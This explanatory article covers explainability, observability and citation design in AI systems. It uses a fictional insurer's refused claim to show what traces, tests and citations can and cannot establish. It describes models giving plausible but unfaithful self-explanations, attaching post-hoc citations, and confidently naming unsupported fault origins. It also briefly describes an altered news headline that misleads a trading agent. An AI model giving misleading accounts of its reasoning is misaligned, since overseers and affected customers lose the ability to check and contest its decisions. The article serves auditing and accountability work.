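# Explainability and observability in AI systems: can a model's cited reasons be trusted and checked?

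## What is the difference between observing an AI system and asking it to explain itself?

Observability is how well outsiders can work out, from the records an AI system leaves, what it did and what state it was in. Explainability is the extent to which people can get an understandable account of why the system produced a result. Both matter most when a decision affects someone who may contest it, such as a loan applicant or a customer with an insurance claim. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found financial firms cautious about using AI for critical business decisions, but expected such use to spread.

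Large language models complicate the distinction because the model that makes a decision can also write an explanation of it, with citations. This explanation is more output from the same process that produced the decision, although it reads like a report of what happened inside the model. An organisation can keep a perfect record of the explanation without learning whether it is true.

### How a language model produces an answer

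A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to statistical models that predicted a word from the few words before it. Most current models use the Transformer, a neural network design that weighs every token in the input against every other.

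The model usually picks by a random draw among the most likely candidates, so the same input can produce different outputs. If a reviewer reruns a disputed case and gets a different result, the cause may be chance alone.

A model draws on two sources of information. Its context is all the text it receives for one run, including instructions, the case file and any documents that other software has fetched. Its parametric memory is the information stored during training in its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network. If someone asks whether a household policy covers slow leaks, the model may answer from the policy wording in its context or from the many similar policies in its training data, and it can produce the same sentence either way.

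In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context, often with an instruction to cite them. Organisations do this to reduce hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements, and to let users check an answer against its source (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*). The model can still draw on its parametric memory, so the retrieved passages are only one possible source of its answer.

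### Observing a system from outside

Before an AI system is used, the developer or the buyer tests it by running it on cases with known answers and counting the errors. During use, staff monitor it by choosing some measures, such as response time or the share of claims refused, and setting an alert for when one of them leaves its normal range. Somebody has to decide in advance what to test or monitor. Observability is about whether the records are good enough to answer questions that nobody thought of in advance.

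The word "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman considered a system whose state an engineer cannot measure directly. The state is the smallest set of numbers that suffices to predict the system's future behaviour. The engineer can measure only the output, perhaps with a single gauge. Kalman called a quantity in the state observable if measuring the output over a finite time determines its exact value, and he called the system completely observable if every such quantity is observable. For the linear systems in the paper, he proved a test for complete observability and showed that determining the state of a completely observable system with n state variables never takes more than n measurements.

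Some systems fail the test. Suppose two tanks drain at the same proportional rate, and the only gauge shows their combined contents. If they start with x₁ and x₂ litres, the gauge reads (x₁ + x₂)e^(−t) at time t. Tanks that start with 30 and 70 litres therefore give exactly the same curve as tanks that start with 50 and 50, and neither a more precise gauge nor more readings would distinguish them. If the tanks drain at different rates, two readings are enough to recover both levels. Kalman used nearly this arrangement, two identical components whose outputs add up, to illustrate the companion property of controllability. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) shows that, for linear systems in general, the relations between inputs and outputs determine only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable.

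The theorem does not carry over to a language model, which is not a small linear system. The tank example is still a useful warning that the problem may be the wrong kind of data rather than too little of it. If two different internal processes would leave the same records, a reviewer cannot determine which one took place by collecting more of those records.

Software engineers later borrowed the term "observability". OpenTelemetry is a project that maintains common tools for collecting data about running software. Its *Observability primer* defines observability as the ability to understand a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. The data are mainly logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over a period) and traces (records of one request's path through the parts of a system). In an AI system, a trace is the time-ordered record of one run, from the inputs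 and retrieved documents to the outputs and any human action. Under OpenTelemetry's standard, developers should be able to investigate a fault without first having to add new recording.

The primer also presents observability as a way to help answer the question "Why is this happening?" In ordinary software, that usually means finding the component that failed. Traces do this well for AI systems too, for instance by showing that the search step fetched last year's edition of a policy. But if the search step fetched the right edition and the model still made a strange decision, the trace records the model's input and output text and little about what happened in between.

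Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *TRACCIA*, present a commercial governance platform that their company develops. They make a useful distinction by calling observability descriptive, since logging an event does not enforce a policy or stop a model from doing something undesirable. They are less convincing when they include the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer, in the trace as a way to retrieve the reasoning behind an action. A log can prove that the model wrote those words, but no log can establish whether they match what drove the action.

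### Explaining a result

Regulators have not agreed on what explainability is, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected several definitions. US banking agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks whether the person affected by a decision can understand how the system arrived at it. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A technical report could therefore meet the US definition but not the OECD's.

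Sources also disagree about how explainability differs from interpretability. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how its inner workings arrived there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses these meanings in its risk management framework. According to JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*, the framework calls a system explainable if somebody can explain its mechanisms, and interpretable if somebody can explain why it made a particular prediction. A buyer who requires an "explainable" system in a contract should therefore specify which meaning they intend.

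The methods differ in where the explanation comes from. In one approach, mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the network's components and try to work out which of them produce a given behaviour. This gets closest to the actual cause, but customers of proprietary models often lack the access it requires. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because other companies supplied the models. Even with access, most readers could not follow a complete description of a large network, given a theory cited in the same paper that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once.

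Another approach analyses a model's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings. LIME, one such method, makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a much simpler model to the results. In the notation of Atakishiyev and colleagues, where f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME chooses the g that minimises L(f, g) + λΩ(g). L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on cases close to the one being explained, Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. The simple model approximates the original near that case but may be wrong elsewhere. SHAP, a related method, divides a prediction among the input features. An insurer could use it to tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on a premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%.

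Counterfactual explanations are easier for a layperson to use. They give the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. For example, a bank that refused a loan at an income of £30,000 would have granted it at £45,000. A reviewer can apply the same idea, without special mathematics, to check a model. In this counterfactual test, the reviewer changes one part of the input, reruns the model and sees whether the decision changes.

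Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list serious weaknesses in these after-the-fact techniques. The explanation may not match the model's actual decision, a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation, and there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. With language models, somebody also has to decide what counts as one "feature" of the input, because a claims file is pages of prose rather than a table with columns for income and driving history.

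The remaining approach is to ask the model. A self-explanation may be a sentence of reasons, a chain of thought or a set of citations; Wallat and colleagues class citations that a model generates along with its answer as self-explanations. Self-explanations are easy to obtain and anyone can read them, but they depend on what the model writes about itself. Inspection and input-output analysis have their own faults, but the evidence they provide does not have this weakness. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider it unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they show to users. projectvail notes in *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* that a reader can follow each step of a visible chain of thought and still not know why the model produced that chain and not another.

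### One refused claim and four questions

In a fictional example, a household insurer uses a language model to decide water-damage claims. The model refuses a claim and cites clause 4.2 of the policy, which excludes gradual leaks. Clause 4.5 restores cover for hidden leaks that the customer reports within 30 days. The file in the model's context also contains a note about the customer's earlier claims, which are not grounds for refusal under the policy.

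A reviewer who opens this file can ask four things:

1. What did the system do?
2. How often is it right?
3. Does the source support the decision?
4. Did the source drive the decision?

A good trace records what the system did. It shows that the model received both clauses and the note, that it wrote a refusal citing clause 4.2, and that a claims handler approved the letter two minutes later. The refusal can be wrong even if all of these facts are certain.

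Testing measures how often the system is right. Suppose the insurer ran the model on 1,000 settled claims and it agreed with experienced handlers on 950. That is useful to know before buying the system, but the customer with the wet wall cannot tell from the total whether this claim resembles the 950 or the 50 where the model and handlers disagreed. The score also does not show how the model reached its answers. If customers with many earlier claims also had more invalid claims in the test set, a model that relied on the note would have scored well.

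Whether the source supports the decision is a matter for someone who reads the policy and looks at the facts of the leak. Clause 4.2 on its own seems to justify the refusal. Read together with clause 4.5 it may not, depending on whether the leak was hidden and when the customer reported it. Whether the source drove the decision depends on something else again, namely what would have happened without clause 4.2, or without the note. The possibilities combine freely:

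| The leak | What drove the refusal | Is the refusal right? | Does clause 4.2 support it? | Did clause 4.2 drive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view for months | Clause 4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In plain view for months | The note on earlier claims | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden, reported in time | Clause 4.2; the model overlooked clause 4.5 | No | No, clause 4.5 restores cover | Yes |
| Hidden, reported in time | The note on earlier claims | No | No, clause 4.5 restores cover | No |

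The customer gets the same letter in every row. A careful reader of the file can tell whether the leak was visible or hidden, but not whether the clause or the note caused the output, because for a given leak the inputs and output are the same either way. As with the two tanks, observation can't settle the cause. Unlike the owner of the tanks, the insurer can intervene by removing the note from the file and rerunning the claim, several times because of the random draw.

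Organisations are most likely to accept the case in which the model refused a visible leak because of the note, since the outcome was right and the cited clause fits. The refusal may not have harmed this customer. But the next customer with a similar note may have a hidden leak and a valid claim, and a model that responds to the note will refuse that claim too and cite the same clause. The case of the hidden leak and the overlooked clause needs a different remedy. There the model gave its real reason, and the reason was bad, so a handler who knows the policy can catch the error by reading the letter.

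Knowing what drove a decision doesn't answer the other questions either. An insurer could prove that clause 4.2 caused this refusal and still not know how the model performs on other claims, or whether a handler overrode the recommendation before the letter went out.

### Correct, faithful and plausible

People easily confuse the correctness of a decision with the correctness of a citation. A decision is correct if it is the right outcome given the policy and the facts, while a citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement it accompanies. For example, a letter that wrongly refuses a claim can still correctly cite clause 4.2 for the statement "the policy excludes gradual leaks". Wallat and colleagues point out that a model can also repeat a false statement from a document and cite that document correctly.

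*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A faithful citation has to support the statement and also have helped cause it. Researchers call it post-rationalization when a model reaches an answer first and then attaches a source that fits. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

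An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that this may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. A garbled explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), developers train language models in ways that favour plausible explanations at the expense of faithful ones, and most evaluations of self-explanations have also measured plausibility. That seems hard to avoid when human raters do the judging, since they can tell whether an explanation reads well but not what caused the answer.

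Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions vary with the task and the model. A claim that a model's explanations are faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

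"Faithfulness" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input, where the output agrees with the material the user supplied, from faithfulness to the model's own decision process. Wallat and colleagues note that some researchers also use "answer faithfulness" for what is really citation correctness. A report that a product's answers are 98% faithful may well mean that 98% of them agree with the retrieved documents. The refusal caused by the note on earlier claims would pass such a check whenever the leak had been in plain view.

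"Explainability" is also used loosely, often to mean little more than traceability to a source passage. projectvail gives citing a retrieved source as an example, and a scheme that Atakishiyev and colleagues report counts retrieval-augmented generation among the ways to explain an individual output. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, does list record-keeping and explainability as separate considerations. Its earlier draft, as summarized in Mondaq's *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management*, linked records to reproducibility and traceability, and separately asked that insurers be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, in language suited to the audience. An explanation can be meaningful and suited to its audience but still be false. NIST's (2021) four principles for explainable AI address this with separate requirements that an explanation be understandable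 and that it correctly reflect the system's process. A link from the refusal letter to clause 4.2 would count as explainability in the looser sense, but under NIST's principles the insurer would also have to show that the clause, not the note, produced the refusal.

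## What can tests, logs and monitoring show about a single decision?

An insurer that has to defend a refused claim usually starts with the test results and logs it already has. Test results describe many decisions at once, while logs record only the parts of a single decision that passed through the insurer's software.

### What an error rate covers

Suppose auditors draw 400 of last quarter's decisions at random, ask experienced handlers to decide each claim again, and find 12 errors. The observed error rate is 12/400, or 3%. Another random 400 would probably have given a slightly different number, so the auditors also report a range. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true error rate p for which

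|0.03 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/400).

An observed rate of 3% would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If auditors repeatedly calculate intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate.

The interval describes the average error rate across all of last quarter's claims, but the rate can vary by type of claim. Suppose 20 of the 400 claims involved hidden leaks, and those 20 accounted for 8 of the 12 errors. The model then got 40% of the hidden leaks wrong and about 1% of everything else. The 40% is more relevant to a customer with a hidden leak, but it rests on only 20 cases, and the same formula gives a range of about 22% to 61%. If the auditors narrow the group further, say to hidden leaks in older houses, they soon have too few cases to estimate a rate. Even an exact rate for the right group would give only the probability that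 this refusal is wrong.

Rare kinds of claim may not appear in the sample. If a type makes up one claim in a thousand, a random sample of 400 claims has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of that type.

The error rate also goes out of date. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how well it handles them. After a hard winter, hidden leaks might rise from 5% of claims to 20%. Even if the model's error rates for claims with and without hidden leaks stayed the same, it would then be wrong on nearly 9% of all claims instead of 3%. The model can change too. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of language models that trade securities, note that vendors update the models they host, so a firm may not be running the version it validated. After such an update, the 400 audited decisions will have been made by a different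 model from the one in use.

A system may also decide the same claim differently on different runs. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which Khatchadourian (2026) reran financial systems on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most capable models were 50% to 96% repeatable.

Monitoring can catch these changes, but slowly when errors are rare. If handlers recheck 50 decisions a week and the true error rate stays at 3%, they will find three or more errors in about one week in five, so one bad week is weak evidence that anything has changed. The share of claims refused is easier to track because nobody has to recheck decisions, but it also changes with the weather. An alert helps an individual customer most when it leads staff to reopen the decisions made since the change.

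### A trace of the refused claim

The insurer's best record of this particular refusal is its trace. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, with its start and end times and its place in the run. A thorough trace of the fictional refusal might contain the following:

| Time | Operation | What the trace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Software assembles the case | The claim form, a plumber's report and the note on earlier claims |
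| 09:14:03 | Software searches the policy | The search query, the policy edition, and the text of clauses 4.2 and 4.5 |
| 09:14:04 | Software calls the model | The model's name and version, its settings and the complete prompt |
| 09:14:06 | Model requests a tool call | A lookup in the claims database, with the date on which the customer reported the leak |
| 09:14:09 | Model writes its answer | A refusal and a letter that cites clause 4.2 |
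| 09:16:10 | Handler approves the letter | The handler's name, the approval and the absence of any edits |

A reviewer can use the model version to find the test results that apply to this decision. The prompt includes the insurer's instructions, which may be at fault, for instance if nobody told the model to look for exceptions to an exclusion. The search results included clause 4.5, the exception for hidden leaks, so a failed search does not explain why the model missed it. The model also received the reporting date, one of the facts it needed to apply the clause.

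The last entry establishes that an employee released the letter after two minutes. It doesn't establish that the employee read clause 4.5.

A trace can also prove an explanation false. If, according to the letter, the insurer considered an engineer's report, but a complete trace contains no such report, that statement is untrue.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

Real traces often contain less than this. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for generative AI, a shared set of field names and rules that lets one company's tools read another's records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the record of a model call to include the kind of operation, the provider and, if available, the name of the requested model. It recommends also recording the model that actually responded, the number of tokens, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random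 the choice of words is. Separate fields for the requested and responding models help the insurer notice vendor updates. A request for "gpt-4" might get an answer from "gpt-4-0613", and a change in the second name would indicate a new version.

OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording the instructions, the prompt and the output optional. A developer can follow the conventions and still leave the reviewer with a record showing that a model call took place at 09:14:04, used 6,200 tokens and ended normally. The record would not include the clauses, the note or the letter. Developers have a reason to leave these out, since OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. Those who do record messages may shorten or filter them.

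The conventions are also unfinished and still have "Development" status. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June 2026, with version 1.42.0, the project moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August, and Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention none.

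Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, described teams that believed their data followed version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions when it was older or non-standard. A contract that asks only for "OpenTelemetry-compatible" logs therefore guarantees little about what the logs will contain. An insurer that wants to review individual decisions should list the fields it needs, including the prompt and the output, and then inspect some real traces.

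### Noticing a failure and finding its origin

Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how much the missing content matters in *TelemetrySuffBench*. Their software generated 312 traces of agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Each agent had to update a specific ticket, document or order. In 216 of the traces, the software planted a fault in which one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and the error didn't show until a later step acted on it. Five language models then read the traces and had to decide whether a failure had occurred and which step had introduced it.

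When the traces contained only fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's, the models scored between 99.5% and 100% on detecting failures, using a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. But they found the origin of a failure at most 0.5% of the time, and about 99% of their answers pointed to the step where the damage became visible. With full traces, they found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu hid only which reference each component had chosen, accuracy fell to zero for all five models. Zhu and Pu chose the OpenTelemetry fields conservatively, so a team that also records prompts and outputs might do better than 0.5%.

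Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones. On 218 recorded failures from three public agent systems, the same models identified the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, even with full traces. Results were similar on Who&When, an earlier benchmark for systems in which several agents work together. Ren and colleagues report that the best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

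Zhu and Pu also built pairs of traces that looked identical although the fault had begun in different places. The models could not tell from the traces where the fault had begun, and their instructions were to answer that the evidence was insufficient. When the identical traces were rich in detail, two of the five models named a single origin every time, and the model that did so least often still did in 12.5% of cases. An insurer that uses a language model to investigate its logs therefore risks getting a definite answer that the logs do not support.

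### How strong is each kind of record?

Ren and colleagues propose testing observability by asking whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They list ten signals that a firm should record. Studies most often record the agent's reasoning and stated confidence, its time-stamped inputs, and the model's version and configuration. Fewer record messages between agents, evaluation over time, and changes in the agent's memory. Studies least often record human interventions, external records, reruns on identical inputs, and links from each order to the intent behind it.

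They then rank the evidence much as a financial auditor would, from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's own account of its reasoning and confidence
2. Internal records, such as logs of orders and tool calls
3. Repeating the decision or testing it under altered conditions
4. Inspecting the model's internals
5. Confirmation from outside, such as a broker's records

The ranking of evidence depends on its source, how it was tested, and who could have altered it. A log that the agent can rewrite counts as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

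A fictional trade in the survey illustrates the difference. An altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that Nvidia's prospects are good. It orders 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. The agent explains, with 90% confidence, that the upgrade signals a rise. But the original news source contains no such headline, and the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares instead of the 3,000 in the agent's books, because the broker filled only part of the second order. Reading the agent's explanation more closely would not have uncovered either problem.

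Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded all five things they consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link between an order and the intent behind it, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. The closest studies recorded three. The result is provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. It also covers only published research, and trading firms may keep better records than academics do.

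The ranking works well for establishing what happened, but less well for establishing why. A broker can confirm how many shares the agent bought, but not why it bought them. A dated email from the customer could prove that the insurer heard about the leak in time. That would be strong evidence against the refusal, but it would not show whether the model had overlooked clause 4.5 or reacted to the note on earlier claims. To find the cause, the insurer would need to repeat the decision under altered conditions or inspect the model, although both rank below outside confirmation.

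### A passage in the context may have had no effect

The trace shows that both clauses and the note were in the model's context, but not how much each contributed to the refusal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's trace records what each step did but not what that step relied on, so a reviewer has to infer the connections. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also separates what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it.

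*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that groups the events in an agent's trace and links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. This should save a reviewer a lot of searching. The links show that evidence for a claim exists, but they don't show that the evidence led the model to make the claim.

As a precaution, Ren and colleagues suggest marking every link in a record as observed, declared or inferred. The insurer's software logged clause 4.2 entering the prompt, so that link is observed. The link from the clause to the refusal is only declared, because it rests on the model's citation. A trace that draws an unlabelled arrow between the clause and the refusal would hide the fact that nobody observed one producing the other.

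Logs are much better at proving that a document had no direct influence, because a document that never entered the context cannot have affected the answer from there. The insurer could remove the note on earlier claims before the software calls the model, and the trace would then confirm for every claim that the note was absent. Telling the model to ignore the note is a weaker safeguard, since no log can confirm that the model followed the instruction. Removing the note may still leave similar information in the context, because the plumber's report might mention that this is the third leak in a year.

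### Are good records enough?

Naik and colleagues describe observability as providing "immutable ground truth" about opaque AI systems, and they argue that regulators cannot enforce rules without the proof that continuous recording supplies. Their platform adds a cryptographic fingerprint to each record so that later changes can be detected. Their argument has merit, because a log of operations does not depend on the model's description of itself. It can settle a dispute about whether the software used the wrong policy edition or a handler skipped an approval. But a fingerprint protects only what was recorded, so it cannot reveal that the developers left the prompt out of the log.

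Nian and colleagues reply that a record is useful for an audit only if it supports a verdict. The auditor must be able to establish what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. If a log lists a database query but omits its wording and results, the auditor knows that the query took place but cannot reconstruct it. They also prove that if deciding whether a system followed a rule requires a field that none of the relevant records contains, an auditor cannot decide from the log, however many events it holds. Suppose the insurer requires the model to look up the reporting date before refusing a claim under clause 4.2. If the trace omits the names of the tools the model used, nobody can tell from it whether the model complied.

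Better records don't have to slow a system down much. In one set of tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, object that even a complete record may not reach anyone who can act on it. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 40 clearly described the agent's access to tools and 37 described monitoring or traces. Only 6 made clear where somebody could stop an action before it took effect, 2 described how to undo or repair an action, and 1 described how an affected person could challenge it. They chose the documents deliberately rather than at random, one person did most of the classification, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that developers find it easier to describe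 what agents do than what happens after a mistake.

Shi and DiFranzo therefore distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority behind it, the person responsible and a procedure that can change the result. The refused customer may have no accountability evidence even if the insurer's trace is flawless. The letter would need to identify the decision and say who can review it, and the reviewer would need access to the trace and the power to pay the claim. Otherwise the customer has to prove the error without seeing the thorough logs that the insurer can cite.

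Both replies are persuasive about what an organisation should add to its logs, but the additions do not show what caused the model's decision. A refusal caused by the note on earlier claims could still have the required lookup, a valid approval and a fair appeal procedure. A customer whose leak was hidden might win on appeal, and the insurer could correct that refusal without ever learning that the note was affecting other claims.

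### The cost of recording everything

The prompts and outputs a reviewer most needs are also the most intrusive to keep. A water-damage file may contain photographs of someone's home, bank details and remarks about a family's health. Copying the whole file into a logging system exposes it to engineers who would not otherwise see it.

Logs also expose employees to monitoring. The two-minute gap before approval is evidence about how carefully the handler checked the letter, but a manager could also use it to rank staff by speed. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues (2025) showing that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. Only 9 of the 63 documents they examined clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

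Their remedy is to record data for a stated purpose, limit access by role, and give different people different views of the same record. A customer would see the action, its stated basis and how to get it corrected, while an auditor would also see policy versions and overrides. They also propose limiting how long an organisation keeps the data, and keeping it longer once a dispute begins. The insurer has to consider both its appeals process and any legal duty to keep logs when it sets those limits. If it deletes prompts after 30 days but gives customers 90 days to appeal, many appeals will arrive after the evidence has been deleted.

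## How does a model attach citations to its answer?

The letter refusing the water-damage claim cites clause 4.2, and the trace shows that the clause was in the model's context. How much more a reviewer can learn from the citation depends on how the system produced it. Some systems choose a source before writing the letter, while others look for one only after writing the whole letter, and both may produce identical letters.

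Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found 126 approaches that used outside documents. In 58% of these, the system retrieved documents before the model wrote its answer, and in 18% it searched only afterwards. Another 20% relied on documents that the user had put in the prompt, and in the remaining 4% the model decided while writing whether to search. A system that retrieves documents early can still choose its citations late, which gives four main designs:

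| Design | Order of steps | When the source enters | When the system picks the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Answer, search for support, attach it | After the answer | After the answer |
| Read, answer, match | Retrieve, answer, match documents to sentences | Before the answer | After the answer |
| Cite while writing | Retrieve, write sentences and citations together | Before the answer | During the answer |
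| Evidence first | Retrieve, select passages, write from them | Before the answer | Before the answer |

### Adding citations to a finished answer

In the answer-first design, the model answers from what it learned in training. Software then splits the answer into sentences, searches a document collection for a passage that resembles each one, and attaches that passage as a citation. Because most household policies exclude gradual leaks, the insurer's model might write that this policy does too, and the software would then find clause 4.2. The clause may support the refusal, but it can't have caused it, because the model wrote the answer before the software found the clause.

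If the model reads the retrieved documents before it answers, clause 4.2 may have influenced the refusal. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system for searching very large amounts of text that matches documents to the answer in a separate, later step:

Z = C(a, E(q))

Here q is the question, E(q) is the evidence the system retrieved, a is the finished answer, and Z is the set of documents to cite. The matching step mainly shortens the list of sources. Without it, the answers were just as good, but the average number of cited documents rose from 2.31 to 5.00.

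According to *MegaMem*, the step removes sources that are "unsupported or unused". It can check for support but not for use, because C receives only the answer and the evidence. Both can be the same whether clause 4.2 or the note on earlier claims caused the refusal.

Wallat and colleagues call both methods unfaithful "by design". That is slightly too strong for systems that match the answer to documents the model has read, since the matched passage may happen to be one that influenced the answer, though a reader couldn't tell from the citation whether it did.

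Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes two modes. In "accurate" mode, the default, the model finishes its answer and then adds citations. In "fast" mode, it cites as it writes. "Accurate" refers to how precisely the citations line up with parts of the finished text, but a buyer could easily think it means that the citations show more accurately where the answer came from.

### Citing while writing, or choosing the evidence first

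Developers usually get a model to cite while it writes by numbering the retrieved documents and telling the model to put the right number after each statement. The model then generates "[2]" the same way it generates the rest of its text. Wallat and colleagues note that such a citation may be faithful but isn't guaranteed to be. The number normally follows the statement, so the model has already written a statement such as "the policy excludes gradual leaks" when it picks a source for it.

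A model can also copy its citations from the instructions. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles text, audio and video. Of 120 answers that cited a stretch of an audio recording, 32 repeated the example time span from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%. An insurer that adds a citation requirement to a tested system should therefore test it again, because the requirement may change the system's decisions as well as its letters.

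Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order. Their system works in three steps:

1. The model selects short passages from the documents.
2. It groups the passages, one group for each sentence it plans to write.
3. It writes one sentence at a time from the group assigned to it.

In the last step, the model looks for the sentence sᵢ₊₁ that maximises p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁), its probability given the sentences so far and the next group of passages, Cᵢ₊₁. The passages in that group automatically become the sentence's citations.

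On questions that needed long answers, an automatic checker found support for 78.7% of sentences, compared with 49.8% when the same underlying model cited while writing. The cited text also shrank from about 2,150 tokens per sentence to 65, which makes it much quicker to check. In summaries of several documents, however, the share of supported sentences fell from 88.7% to 79.5%.

This design gives the best reason to expect that a cited passage influenced the sentence, but it leaves two gaps. In their prompt-based version, Slobodkin and colleagues marked the selected passages inside the documents and kept much of the surrounding text, so the model could still draw on that text or on what it had learned in training. The model may also select passages for a reason it does not disclose. If the note on earlier claims inclined it towards refusal, it could select clause 4.2, pass over clause 4.5,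 and write a letter that does follow from clause 4.2.

Another obstacle is the number of model calls required. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, point out that selecting evidence first or using a model to add citations afterwards takes several calls, while citing during writing takes only one.

### What an exact quotation guarantees

Models sometimes garble quotations or cite documents that don't exist. Several companies sell interfaces that prevent this, including Anthropic, which launched its Citations feature in January 2025. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software first divides the supplied documents into sentences. The model then writes its answer with references to those sentences in a fixed format. The software turns each reference into a location and copies the text from there. The location is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages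 for a PDF. In the documentation's example, the words "the grass is green" are linked to characters 0 to 20 of a document that begins "The grass is green."

In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) connects the feature to "deterministic quoting", an earlier pattern in which software copies quotations from the source so the model cannot alter them. A reviewer no longer has to wonder whether clause 4.2 exists or reads as quoted. Endex, a financial software company and Anthropic customer, told Anthropic (2025) that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero.

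The documentation guarantees "valid pointers" to the supplied documents. Anthropic's launch announcement also said that the citations point to the passages that Claude, its model, "uses to generate responses". The published mechanism does not establish that Claude used those passages. The software checks that a location exists and copies the words found there, and it would do the same for a passage that had no effect on the answer. Google's *GroundingSupport interface* describes the linked passages only as sources that support a part of the response.

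Anthropic's feature also lets material that can't be cited influence an answer. Developers can attach a title and background information to a document, and the model reads both but can't cite either. It also can't cite images. If the insurer stored the note on earlier claims as background information, the note could influence the decision, but the interface would never list it as a source.

A model can also quote a document exactly but choose the wrong passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) forced models to quote exactly by allowing only tokens that matched the document's text while a model was writing a quotation. On questions from 32 professional fields, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 66 out of 100 for citing the right documents, but only 27 for quoting the right passages in them. In another version,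 the model wrote freely and the software replaced any inexact quotation with the most similar passage from the cited document, so the reader saw an exact quotation that the model hadn't written.

### Is it better to cite during or after writing?

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. Almost all the methods used Llama-3.1-8B. They measured citation correctness as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's citations that were right and R is the share of the reference citations that it found. They measured coverage as the share of reference citations present in the response.

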